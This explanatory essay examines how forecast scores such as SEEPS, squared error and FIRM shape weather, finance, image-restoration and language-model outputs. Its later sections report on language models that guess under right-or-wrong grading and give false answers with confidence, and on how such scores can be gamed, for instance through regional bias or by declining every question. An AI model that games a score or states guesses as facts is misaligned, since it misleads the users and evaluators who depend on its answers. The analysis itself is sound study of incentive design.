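The penalties come from two yes-or-no questions: whether more than 0.2 mm of rain will fall, and whether the rain will be heavy. If the answer to a question is yes on a fraction $p$ of days, the penalty is $1/(2p)$ for a miss and $1/(2(1-p))$ for a false alarm. SEEPS adds the penalties for the two questions. The table shows the totals for a place where half the days are dry, a third have light rain and a sixth have heavy rain.

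| Forecast | Dry observed | Light observed | Heavy observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A forecaster who says "dry" every day gets a penalty of 1 on a third of days and 4 on a sixth, which averages 1 per day. Always saying "light" or always saying "heavy" also averages 1, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. The penalties depend on the climate. The penalty for forecasting a dry day when heavy rain falls is 2.22 where 10% of days are dry and 13.33 where 85% are. Rodwell and colleagues leave out places outside this range because a few large penalties would make the average unreliable.

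They describe SEEPS as "encouraging 'refinement' and discouraging 'hedging'", where refinement means predicting each category as often as it occurs. ECMWF made SEEPS one of its supplementary headline scores and, according to its newsletter article *Developments in precipitation verification*, used it to guide development decisions. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) uses SEEPS for rainfall and also says it discourages hedging. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) uses it for AI forecasts and says it discourages smooth ones.

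SEEPS can discourage the hedge that squared error rewards and still reward a different one. Suppose the storm is equally likely to strike either of two towns, and both have the climate in the table. Under squared error, the best forecast was half a storm at each town. Under SEEPS, forecasting light rain at both towns gives a total penalty of 4, because one town stays dry and the other gets heavy rain. Forecasting heavy rain at one town and a dry day at the other gives a penalty of 5.6 if the forecaster picks the wrong town and zero if she picks the right one, an average of 2.8. But forecasting heavy rain at both towns gives a penalty of only 1.6. SEEPS still penalizes a misplaced storm twice, and here the forecaster avoids the double penalty by forecasting too much rain instead of too little.

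### Where the forecast crosses the climate

Taggart and Loveday, of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, worked out the optimal forecast for SEEPS and a large family of related equitable scores. Under these scores, as under Peirce's, the forecaster should answer yes to a yes-or-no question whenever yes is more likely than usual. A forecaster who gives a single rainfall amount answers many such questions at once. Forecasting 8 mm, for example, means answering yes to "more than 5 mm?" and no to "more than 10 mm?"

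The optimal amount is therefore the one where the answers should switch from yes to no. Rainfall is more likely than usual to exceed any smaller amount and less likely than usual to exceed any larger one. The curves showing the forecast and climatological probabilities of rainfall at or below each amount cross there. Taggart and Loveday prove that if the curves cross only once, that amount is optimal for every score in the family. If they cross several times, one of the crossing points is optimal, but which one depends on how the score weights the thresholds.

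A crossing point can be far from what the forecaster expects. Suppose temperatures at some place have a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C, and the forecaster expects 28 °C tomorrow with a standard deviation of 4 °C. If both distributions are normal, their cumulative distributions cross at 33.3 °C. She should forecast 33.3 °C, even though she thinks there is a 91% chance of a cooler day.

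SEEPS scores a forecast only by its rainfall category, but the category with the lowest expected penalty still depends on the climate. Taggart and Loveday give the example of a forecaster who thinks a day has a 40% chance of being dry, a 50% chance of light rain and a 10% chance of heavy rain. The table shows her expected penalty for each forecast in three climates.

| Share of days that are dry | Usual chance of heavy rain | Forecast "dry" | Forecast "light" | Forecast "heavy" | Best forecast |
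|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.25 | Dry |
| 50% | 17% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.94 | Light |
| 80% | 7% | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.73 | Heavy |

In the wet climate, a dry day is more likely than usual, so she should forecast one, even though she thinks rain is more likely than not. In the dry climate, a 10% chance of heavy rain is above the usual 7%, so she should forecast heavy rain, even though nine out of ten such forecasts would be wrong. Light rain is the most likely category in every row, but it is the best forecast only in the middle row.

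When dry weather and heavy rain are both more likely than usual, SEEPS favours the category whose probability exceeds its usual value $p$ by more, after dividing each excess by $p(1-p)$. In a climate with 70% dry days and 10% heavy ones, a forecaster who gives a dry day a 75% chance and heavy rain a 20% chance should forecast heavy rain. If she moves 9 percentage points from heavy rain to light rain, leaving heavy rain at 11%, she should forecast a dry day.

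### One weather system in nine climates

In Taggart and Loveday's first experiment, a band of showers crosses a continent and passes over nine places, from one where it rains on 10% of days to one where it rains on 90%. At every place, the forecaster gives a 65% chance of any rain, a 23% chance of more than 5 mm and a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. The mean of her forecast is 2.9 mm and the median is 2.5 mm.

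Under a related equitable score that uses exact amounts, the optimal forecast is 11.6 mm in the driest place, even though the forecaster gives only about a 1% chance of more rain than that. In the wettest place, the optimal forecast is 0 mm. She gives rain a 65% chance there, but her 35% chance of no rain is well above the usual 10% for that place.

SEEPS favours heavy rain at the four driest places, light rain at the next two and a dry day at the three wettest. In practice, its limits would exclude only the driest place, where about 91% of days have no more than 0.2 mm of rain.

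Readers would need to know the local climate to interpret a map of such forecasts. The band of showers would appear to weaken as it moved from a dry region to a wet one, although its rain probabilities stayed the same. Taggart and Loveday conclude that SEEPS rewards a model that predicts the movement of the atmosphere well but produces too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones. Developers who tune a model to SEEPS could therefore improve its score by introducing a regional bias. The experiment shows that this incentive exists but does not measure how much it has affected any real model.

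### Do the forecasts match observed frequencies?

Rodwell and colleagues expected refinement because they chose the weights in SEEPS so that a model that never forecasts a dry day, or never forecasts heavy rain, cannot get an expected score better than 0.5. These weights discourage extreme smoothing but do not stop a model from forecasting heavy rain too often.

Taggart and Loveday's second experiment tests whether optimal forecasts predict each category of weather as often as it occurs. The outcome is the sum of two normally distributed parts, one predictable and one unpredictable. The forecaster knows the value of the predictable part but only the distribution of the unpredictable part. One forecaster issues the mean and another issues the crossing point. The three categories have probabilities of about 66%, 23% and 11%, which are fairly typical of SEEPS. The figures in the table follow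 from the formulas and settings in the paper.

| | Observed | Mean forecast | Crossing-point forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability, mostly unpredictable weather | 1 | 0.45 | 4.24 |
| Variability, mostly predictable weather | 1 | 0.89 | 1.62 |
| "Heavy" days, mostly unpredictable weather | 11% | 0.4% | 39% |
| "Heavy" days, mostly predictable weather | 11% | 9% | 23% |

The mean forecast varies too little, as it did under squared error. The crossing-point forecast varies too much, and the exaggeration is worst when the forecaster knows least. If the mean forecast has correlation $\rho$ with the outcome, the crossing-point forecast varies

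$$\frac{\rho}{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

times as much as the real weather. At a correlation of 0.6, roughly that of a ten-day forecast, this is three times as much.

Whether the mean or the crossing point is closer to the observed frequencies can depend on how predictable the weather is. With three equally common categories and mostly unpredictable weather, the mean falls in the middle category 66% of the time and the crossing point 8%, so the crossing point is slightly closer to the correct 33%. When most of the weather is predictable, the figures are 37% and 21%, and the mean is much closer. Neither forecast reproduces the observed frequencies, so equitability does not guarantee refinement.

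### Relabelling forecasts after the fact

SEEPS does resist one kind of manipulation. Suppose a model has forecast "dry" on 100 days at a place where half the days are dry, and 70 of those forecasts were right. Changing all 100 forecasts to "light" would add 1 to the penalty for each of the 70 dry days and subtract 1 for each of the other 30, whether the rain was light or heavy, so the total penalty would rise by 40.

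Rodwell and colleagues prove more generally that moving a random selection of forecasts from one category to the next improves the expected score only if the original forecasts were very poor. For a change from "dry" to "light" to improve the score, dry weather would have to follow a "dry" forecast less often than it occurs overall.

Taggart and Loveday accept the proof but point out that it concerns changes made after the forecasts and outcomes are known. Hedging in Murphy's sense happens earlier, when the forecaster chooses what to forecast for a particular day. The proof doesn't cover that choice because it assumes that whoever changes the forecasts can't tell one "dry" day from another.

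Suppose the 100 "dry" forecasts included 50 days with a 95% chance of dry weather and 50 with a 45% chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart could change only the second group to "light". On average, the penalty would rise by 1 on 22.5 of those days and fall by 1 on the other 27.5, reducing the total by 5. The total would fall even if dry weather was still the most likely category on those days, for example with a 43% chance of light rain and 12% of heavy rain.

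Rodwell and colleagues acknowledged that statistical post-processing could select forecasts in this way but considered this possibility irrelevant to their study of a physics-based model. It is relevant to a neural network, which can learn from past weather which days to treat differently.

A more direct way to look for weaknesses is to alter forecasts and score them again. *Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* (2024) does this for PAD, a measure of the distance between forecast rain and the observed rain matched with it. Adding rain everywhere, or multiplying the rain by a constant, improved the PAD of two ECMWF forecasts for 11 October 2022. These changes also left more rain unmatched, and the forecasts scored worse on a version of PAD that corrects for unmatched rain. The test found a weakness in the uncorrected measure, but it covers only one day and simple changes.

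Taggart and Loveday recommend that meteorologists stop describing equitable scores for single-valued forecasts as resistant to hedging. They would prefer meteorologists to describe the forecast that each score rewards.

### Equitable scores for probabilities

Scoring probabilities instead of categories might avoid the problem. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved in 2008 that a score that changes smoothly with the stated probability of a yes-or-no event can't be both proper and equitable. Taggart and Loveday drop the smoothness condition and construct scores that are both.

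In the simplest case, the event has a climatological frequency $p$. A forecaster who gives a probability above $p$ loses $p$ if the event does not happen, and one who gives $p$ or less loses $1-p$ if it does. With a frequency of 10%, probabilities of 11% and 99% therefore get the same score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 11% neither gains nor loses by saying 99%, so the score is proper but not strictly proper.

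The diagonal score, a probabilistic score related to SEEPS that ECMWF researchers introduced in 2018, has the same weakness. It depends on which side of the climatological curve the forecast lies, but not on the distance between them. The forecaster who expects 28 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C would get the same expected score if she reported 32 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, or 21.3 °C with a standard deviation of 9 °C. All three distributions cross the climatological one at 33.3 °C. Training a network on this score would not favor the honest distribution over the other two.

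### The alternative: FIRM

For single-valued forecasts, Taggart and Loveday recommend deciding what the number should represent, then choosing a score that is consistent with it. One option is FIRM, a family of scores that Taggart, Loveday and Deryn Griffiths published in 2022. It can use the same three rainfall categories as SEEPS, but its penalties don't depend on how common each category is. In the simplest version, the penalty is 0.5 for a forecast that is one category out and 1 for a forecast that is two out.

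The best forecast is then the category that contains the median. For the forecaster with probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, this is light rain in every climate. It is also light rain at all nine places in the first experiment. A user who considers a missed event nine times as bad as a false alarm can instead choose a version based on the 90th percentile. That version favours more warnings, but the trade-off between missed events and false alarms is the same in every climate.

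Another version of FIRM favours the category that contains the mean. Taggart and Loveday see several advantages in using the mean for rainfall. The means for six-hour periods add up to the daily mean, and the means for parts of a river catchment add up to the mean for the whole catchment, which isn't generally true of medians or crossing points. The mean also responds to changes in the chance of rain and its intensity, whereas the median stays at zero whenever a dry day is more likely than not.

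The drawback is that the mean is smooth. Taggart and Loveday acknowledge that scores requiring an exact mean may favour AI models over physics-based ones. They suggest FIRM as an alternative because it requires only the correct category, but this only partly addresses the problem. In the second experiment, the mean and median are the same, and when the weather is mostly unpredictable they fall in the heavy category on 0.4% of days instead of 11%. A model tuned to the simple version of FIRM would almost never forecast heavy rain at long lead times.

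This was also Gandin and Murphy's reason for wanting equitable scores. They gave an example of a score that leads forecasters to predict near-normal conditions too often, and its penalties are equivalent to those in the simple version of FIRM. Giving the heavy-rain threshold ten times as much weight would make errors at that threshold count more, but would not change the best forecast. Developers who want more forecasts of heavy rain have to choose a higher percentile and accept more false alarms.

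### The case for crossing points

Ben Bouallègue and Taillardat (2025) argued in *Self-Adaptive Quantiles for Precipitation Forecasting* that the crossing point, the forecast that equitable scores reward, could suit some users better than a mean or a fixed percentile. If the forecast probabilities are well calibrated, the crossing point gives the best Peirce score for any rainfall threshold, so a user can choose a threshold later without a new forecast. The paper applies the method to daily rainfall over France.

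The argument depends on how much each type of error harms the user. The Peirce score penalizes a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm if the event occurs on 10% of days, and the ratio is reversed if it occurs on 90% of days. This may be reasonable for someone who wants to know about unusual weather, because people in a dry region may be poorly prepared for heavy rain. It makes less sense for a farmer whose crop suffers the same damage from 10 mm of rain wherever it grows.

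Rodwell and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to encourage model developers to represent every kind of weather, including kinds that are rare in a particular place. They also thought it desirable to penalise wrong forecasts of a common category more heavily. SEEPS may work well for finding such faults in a physics-based model. In one of their case studies, it picked out a large area of northern Europe where ECMWF's model had forecast drizzle but the day was dry.

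### Have developers trained AI models on SEEPS?

Developers can't easily train a neural network on SEEPS directly, because the penalty changes only when a forecast crosses a category boundary. If the boundary for heavy rain is 6 mm, changing a forecast from 2 mm to 3 mm leaves the penalty the same, so the gradient doesn't show whether to raise or lower the forecast. Developers could instead train on a smoothed approximation of SEEPS, or train on another loss and use SEEPS to choose the best version of the model.

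A limited search of published papers found no AI model that developers had trained or selected in either way. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) and *CSU-PCAST* (2025) describe training on forms of the CRPS. *HiRO-ACE* (2025) describes an AI system that produces detailed rainfall maps. Its developers selected a version by comparing how often it produced the most extreme rainfall rates with how often they occurred in the reference data. This improved the extremes, but the comparison doesn't measure whether the rain falls in the right place.

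The incentives that Taggart and Loveday describe are more a risk for future models than an explanation of current results. In *SEEPS4ALL*, Ben-Bouallègue, Prieto-Nemesio and colleagues (2026) found that ECMWF's AIFS had a better SEEPS score than the physics-based model at every lead time up to ten days, measured at European weather stations in summer 2024. AIFS's developers trained it on squared error, so it did not gain this advantage by learning the crossing point.

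Smoothing may still have helped, and *Investigating the use of terrain-following coordinates in AI-driven precipitation forecasts* (2025) goes too far in stating that overly smooth AI forecasts gain no additional benefit under SEEPS. The forecaster in the earlier example has probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, at a place where half the days are dry. If she always forecasts light rain on days with these probabilities, her expected penalty is 0.70. If she instead draws a category at random from her probabilities, so that her forecasts are as varied as the real weather, it is 0.80.

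## Does the same exploitation appear outside weather forecasting?

The formula for the best amount of damping applies to any network scored by squared error on an outcome it can't fully predict. Networks that forecast share prices or sharpen photographs therefore flatten their output too. Language models are usually graded right or wrong, which rewards the opposite fault of giving a definite answer when unsure.

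### Flat forecasts of share prices

Time-series foundation models are large networks that learn from data in many fields and can then forecast a new series, such as sales or electricity demand, with little or no further training. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied such models to the hourly returns (relative price changes) of US shares. The forecasts were almost flat near zero and were little help in predicting which shares would do better than others. Wan and colleagues call this combination forecast collapse.

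To find the cause, they assembled hourly data on 1,000 US shares from 2015 to early 2026. A small network forecast each share's next hour from its previous 96 hours. They trained it on data up to late 2022 and tested it on the rest. They ran the experiment once for returns and once for changes in trading volume, which are much easier to predict. They also varied the training objective. One version used squared error, another used only the correlation, within each hour, between the forecasts and outcomes for all the shares, and a third, called Calibrank, combined the two.

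| Target | Training objective | Forecast variability (1 is realistic) | Correlation across shares | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Squared error | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.00043 |
| Returns | Correlation | 25.3 | 0.124 | 0.42 |
| Returns | Both | 1.84 | 0.126 | 0.0014 |
| Volume | Squared error | 0.39 | 0.530 | 3.19 |
| Volume | Correlation | 0.23 | 0.550 | 7.08 |
| Volume | Both | 0.39 | 0.538 | 3.18 |

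Wan and colleagues attribute the flatness of the collapsed forecasts to how squared error works. It is lowest when a forecast's variability, as a fraction of the outcome's, equals the correlation between the two. That correlation can't exceed the square root of the predictable share of the variance. If 1% of the variance in returns is predictable, even the best possible forecasts should have only a tenth of the real variability. Trading volume is more predictable, so forecasts of it keep much more of the real variability.

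The poor ranking of shares has a different cause. Squared error scores each share separately, so it doesn't measure how the forecasts for different shares relate to one another. In one constructed example with two shares, the squared error stays at 1.40 while the average correlation across shares ranges from 0.371 down to 0.032. The CRPS has the same limitation when it scores each town separately. A perfect forecast of the mean would still rank the shares as well as the data allow, but real networks make errors, and training on squared error does little to favor errors that preserve the ranking.

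Training on correlation alone corrected the ranking but left the forecasts badly scaled, because multiplying every forecast by 25 leaves the correlation unchanged. The combined objective did much better. Across twelve network designs, it raised the average correlation from 0.062 to 0.123, while the average squared error rose by about a third. The flat forecasts would therefore still rank higher on squared error, even though the others would be more informative to an investor choosing between shares.

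The rule doesn't explain all of the flatness. The return forecasts had a variability of 0.027 and a correlation of 0.046, so making them about 1.7 times as variable would have lowered their squared error. Wan and colleagues attribute the shortfall in variability to the network's imperfect fit.

Two published models, TimesFM and Chronos, were also tested on 97 public forecasting tasks. Where simple baseline models could explain at least 30% of the variance, both models' forecasts kept about three quarters of the real variability. On the six tasks where the baselines explained less than 5%, both kept under 6%. Chronos learns a whole distribution rather than training on squared error, and its single forecasts shrink because the middle of a wide distribution moves little from day to day. Flat forecasts on hard targets are therefore a property of single-number summaries more generally. The ranking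 failure has less support because the real-data evidence for it comes only from this one set of shares.

### When a livelier forecast is worse

If returns are unpredictable on average, the best forecast under squared error is zero for every return, which makes the price forecast a flat line. Andreoletti (2026) argues in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* that larger networks then do worse, because they reproduce noise from their training data as spurious movements around that line. In tests on the euro-dollar exchange rate, a transformer had larger errors than a simple linear model in a large majority of cases. Its forecasts looked more like a real price chart, but the movements carried no information.

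*Expectations vs. Realities* (Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho, 2026) proves that single forecasts cannot both minimise squared error and match the overall distribution of outcomes unless the outcome is fully predictable. The paper measures the mismatch by sorting the forecasts and the outcomes from lowest to highest, pairing them by rank, and averaging the distance within each pair. On nine real datasets, accepting up to 5% more squared error reduced the mismatch by a median of 17.3%.

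The formula for damping shows why a small increase in squared error can restore much of the missing variability. At a correlation of 0.6, raising the variability from 0.6, the value that minimizes squared error, to 0.78 increases the error by only 5% but closes almost half the gap to realistic variability. Squared error changes little near its minimum, so a very flat forecast and a moderately flat one score almost the same.

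A forecaster could make this change by simple multiplication, and could match the distribution perfectly by issuing past outcomes in random order. Green and colleagues therefore recommend keeping squared error as the main test and using realism only to choose between models with nearly equal squared error.

### Blurred photographs

A program that restores a noisy or low-resolution photograph also makes a prediction, because many originals could have produced the same poor copy. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, distinguish two ways of judging the result. Distortion is the difference between the restored image and the original, measured by squared error or a similar score. Perceptual quality, or realism, is how closely the restored images as a group resemble real photographs, whether or not each one matches its original.

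The image restoration that minimises expected squared error is the average of all possible originals, weighted by their probability, and an average of sharp images is usually blurred. Blau and Michaeli showed this with grids of handwritten digits and blank squares to which they had added noise. The restorations with the lowest squared error contained blurry digits unlike any in the originals.

They also tried a right-or-wrong score, which gives credit only for reproducing the original exactly. Under this score, the best restoration is the single most probable image, so there is no averaging and no blur. But as the noise increased, more and more of the squares came out blank, because a blank was far more probable than any particular digit image. Only about 9% of the originals were blank, but they were all identical, whereas each of the 54,000 digit images was different.

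Their main theorem covers every measure of distortion, including those designed to imitate human vision. Whenever the original can't be recovered exactly, there is a limit beyond which an algorithm can lower its distortion only by making its images less realistic. Consistent with this, a comparison of 16 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold found that none had both the lowest distortion and the highest realism. Among the best algorithms, those with more realistic images had larger errors.

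For squared error, the price of perfect realism is at most a doubling. One can pay it by drawing an image at random from the possible originals, just as naming one of several equally likely towns doubles the squared error of the smoothed storm forecast. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, later showed that the price is often lower. If $D^*$ is the lowest possible squared error and $P^*$ is the distance between the distribution of those lowest-error restorations and that of real images, the cheapest perfectly realistic method has an error of

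$$D^* + (P^*)^2 \le 2D^*.$$

The damping example gives the same numbers. For a normally distributed quantity and a correlation of 0.6, $D^*$ is 0.64 and $P^*$ is 0.4, so the lowest error possible with perfect realism is 0.80, which matches the forecast with realistic variability. A random draw has an error of 1.28. The method with the lower error amplifies the average until its overall variability is right. It always gives the same answer to the same input, so it doesn't show how many other answers were possible.

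In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition, which requires the restorations of each poor copy to have the same distribution as its possible originals. They prove that the uncertainty in the error, measured by a quantity from information theory, is then at least twice the minimum set by the missing information. Such restorations look sharp because they contain invented detail, which matters if the image is a medical scan.

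### Exploiting the realism score

Measures that judge images by realism alone can be exploited too. In an example from *VHA* (2026), MUSIQ, an automatic measure of image quality, gave a higher score to a restoration that had changed the knitted pattern in the original. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) finds that programs without any randomness can exploit practical measures of realism by behaving erratically, so that tiny changes in the input produce very different detail. Diffusion models still have this problem. According to *When Latents Forget Pixels* (2026), relying more heavily on what a model has learned about typical images improves realism but often adds false detail.

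*VHA* proposes scoring such inventions by asking a vision-language model the same questions about the original and restored images and comparing the answers. The researchers then trained a restoration model on a fast approximation of that score, together with a measure of image quality, and report that scores for both inventions and image quality improved. This is weak evidence of fewer inventions, because the model was trained on measures closely related to those used to evaluate it. Human judgments of the retrained model's images would be a better test.

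### Language models graded right or wrong

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining to answer earns none.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model can answer 600 correctly and has 30% confidence in its answers to the other 400. If it declines to answer those 400, it scores 60%. If it guesses, it scores 72% without any additional knowledge, but it also makes 280 false statements.

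In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this incentive helps explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper proves that declining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes, because some answer always has a chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examines use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, but judging by its instructions, "I don't know" may still score below an answer containing errors.

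Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence $p$ then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$.

| Confidence in the best answer | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
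| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt them and to state the threshold in each question's instructions, since a separate test of honesty would have little influence alongside the many benchmarks that reward guessing. If the threshold is hidden, a model must use one level of caution, which will suit some penalties and not others. A stated threshold works like Murphy and Daan's directive for weather forecasters.

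### How much of the guessing comes from grading?

Language models would make some false statements even without grading. They first learn to predict text under the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper and tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. But birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers grade models later, when they refine them and compare versions. The paper uses the proof and the survey of benchmarks to argue that this grading encourages models to keep guessing. This evidence establishes an incentive but not the size of its effect.

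An experiment on the training reward comes closer to testing the cause. Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers and nothing else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that this often worsens calibration and increases wrong answers in other subject areas. They had the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer, and added a Brier score to the reward:

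$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They report that this improved both accuracy and calibration.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get the best possible score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that has a probability $p$ of being right and reports $p$ as its confidence expects a reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, so it does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score could make absurd answers the better choice again. If a model's best answer had a 10% chance of being right, it would expect about −0.22 for giving that answer with honest confidence, and zero for an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

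This reward doesn't train a model to decline to answer, because $p^2$ is never negative. Readers can instead ignore answers below the confidence they require.

### How often do current models guess?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its main index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, so answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

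The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. In early September 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43. These figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of nearly three quarters.

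This difference doesn't by itself show that grading caused the guessing. The models differ in size, training data and their developers' choices about when a model should decline. The rates are also based on different questions, since a model that knows more is left with harder ones. To isolate the effect of grading, developers would have to train copies of the same model under different grading rules.

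The hallucination rate is also easy to exploit, because a model that declines every question scores a perfect 0%. When they don't know the answer, Claude Fable 5.1 usually guesses and MiniCPM5-1B almost never does, so Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first by accuracy but MiniCPM5-1B has the lower hallucination rate.

### Timid and bold answers from the same belief

The same belief can produce a timid forecast when the score is squared error and a bold one when answers are graded right or wrong. Suppose someone has to give the year a bridge opened. She thinks there is a 30% chance it was 1905, 25% that it was 1925, 25% that it was 1930 and 20% that it was 1940.

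| Score | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 1923 |
| Absolute error | 1925 |
| Right or wrong, no penalty | 1905 |
| Right or wrong, penalty of 1 for errors | "I don't know" |

To minimize her expected squared error, she should name a year in which she is certain the bridge did not open. If her answer is only marked right or wrong, she should name 1905, although she thinks that year is probably wrong.

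## Is a smoothed forecast dishonest, or the right answer to the question the score asks?

1923 was the right answer for someone who wanted the year with the lowest expected squared error, but it misled anyone who asked when the bridge opened. Similarly, whether a smoothed weather map is a hedge or a correct answer depends largely on what the forecaster was supposed to report, and people who compare weather models often don't state this.

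### The case for the smooth map

Gneiting wants forecasters to know either the score or the directive in advance. If the score is squared error, a network that learns to predict the mean has done what a competent statistician would do. Meteorologists have used squared error for so long that developers could take it as a standing instruction. Gneiting reviewed papers from four meteorological journals in 2008 and found that 98 of the 109 that reported average forecast scores used squared error.

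Defenders of smooth maps can also point out that Murphy's definition of hedging, read strictly, covers sharp maps too. In the two-town example, a map with half a storm at each town and a map with a whole storm at one town are both hedged, because neither matches the forecaster's judgment.

Murphy would probably have accepted this. He called ignoring uncertainty in forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage quoted by Barbara Brown of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. The remedy is to issue probabilities, which a sharper map doesn't supply. His definition therefore gives no reason to prefer a physics-based model's single map to a smooth one.

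### The case against it

Bonavita and Geer object that smoothing can distort comparisons between models. They warn of "possible gaming of RMSE by a reduction in forecast activity" in physics-based models as well as AI ones. A physics-based model calculates one possible state of the atmosphere, and people read its map that way, looking for the position of a front or the depth of a low. If another model's map shows an average of many possible states, that model can score better because it is forecasting something different. ECMWF took FuXi off its public charts because the model's forecasts resembled the ensemble mean, so it evidently thought the difference mattered to users.

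But an ensemble mean is just as smooth, and few people would call it dishonest, because readers can tell from its name that it is an average. Bonavita and Geer themselves consider the ensemble mean's damping a success if the stated aim is the smallest error for a given correlation.

They also accept that total error matters most to people who use forecasts. They are concerned because developers can't tell from RMSE alone whether a new model has more information or is only better calibrated.

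The defence of the smooth map is also incomplete, because a forecast can be optimal for a score that nobody should want to optimise. For nine common yes-or-no scores, Wilson and Ebert list the probability above which a forecaster should predict an event. For the hit rate, the share of actual events that she predicted, that probability is 0, so she does best by forecasting a tornado every day. For the false alarm ratio, the share of her warnings that were wrong, it is 1, so she should warn only when she is certain. Proving that the mean is optimal for squared error therefore doesn't prove that it belongs on a weather map, because someone also has to want the mean.

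### What a directive would settle

A smooth map is the right answer, and a sharp one is wrong, if a weather centre asks for the mean of the possible outcomes, but a smooth map is wrong if the centre asks for one plausible state of the atmosphere.

However, no score for single forecasts can enforce the request for a plausible state. If a forecaster draws a state at random from her distribution, her expected score is the average of the expected scores of all the states she might have drawn, which can't be better than the best of them. Some fixed forecast therefore does at least as well as the random draw under any such score, so training on the score doesn't favour the draw. Even the adjusted loss that sharpened GraphCast favours an amplified average.

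Gneiting and colleagues take a middle position. They consider it "principally superior" to name the score in advance, but unfair when only some competitors can train on it. They add that without a named score, it isn't clear what a physics-based model's single forecast should aim for. They see a much smaller problem with probability forecasts, because every strictly proper score encourages forecasters to be as precise as they can while keeping their probabilities accurate.

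### Consistency, quality and value

Murphy described three ways a forecast can be good, which he called consistency (it matches the forecaster's judgment), quality (it matches outcomes) and value (it benefits users). Consistency in this sense differs from the consistency of a "consistent score".

Consistency between a forecast and the forecaster's judgment is hard to check even in people. Brooks and Doswell (1996) did not address it in their own evaluation because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments. A network trained on squared error may contain nothing that corresponds to a judgment apart from the map it produces, in which case the forecast and the judgment can't differ. If the range of outcomes in its training data is treated as its judgment instead, no single map would match it. On either view, the charge of dishonesty applies no more to a smooth map than to a sharp one.

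Forecast quality has several aspects, and smoothing improves squared error but makes the forecast's variability less realistic. Murphy warned that a forecast's value may not rise steadily with its quality unless one takes these aspects into account.

Suppose tomorrow's minimum temperature is equally likely to be −3 °C or 5 °C. A fruit grower will lose her crop if there is frost, unless she pays to protect it. A smoothed forecast shows the mean, 1 °C, so she does nothing. A realistic forecast shows one of the two temperatures at random, so she protects the crop half the time, whether or not frost is coming.

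| Forecast she acts on | Expected cost if protection costs 1 | Expected cost if protection costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean temperature | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| One realistic outcome | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance of frost | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The realistic map is more useful to her than the mean when protection is cheap, even though its expected squared error is twice as large, and less useful when protection is expensive. The probability is at least as useful as either map at both prices.

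### Do better scores lead to better decisions?

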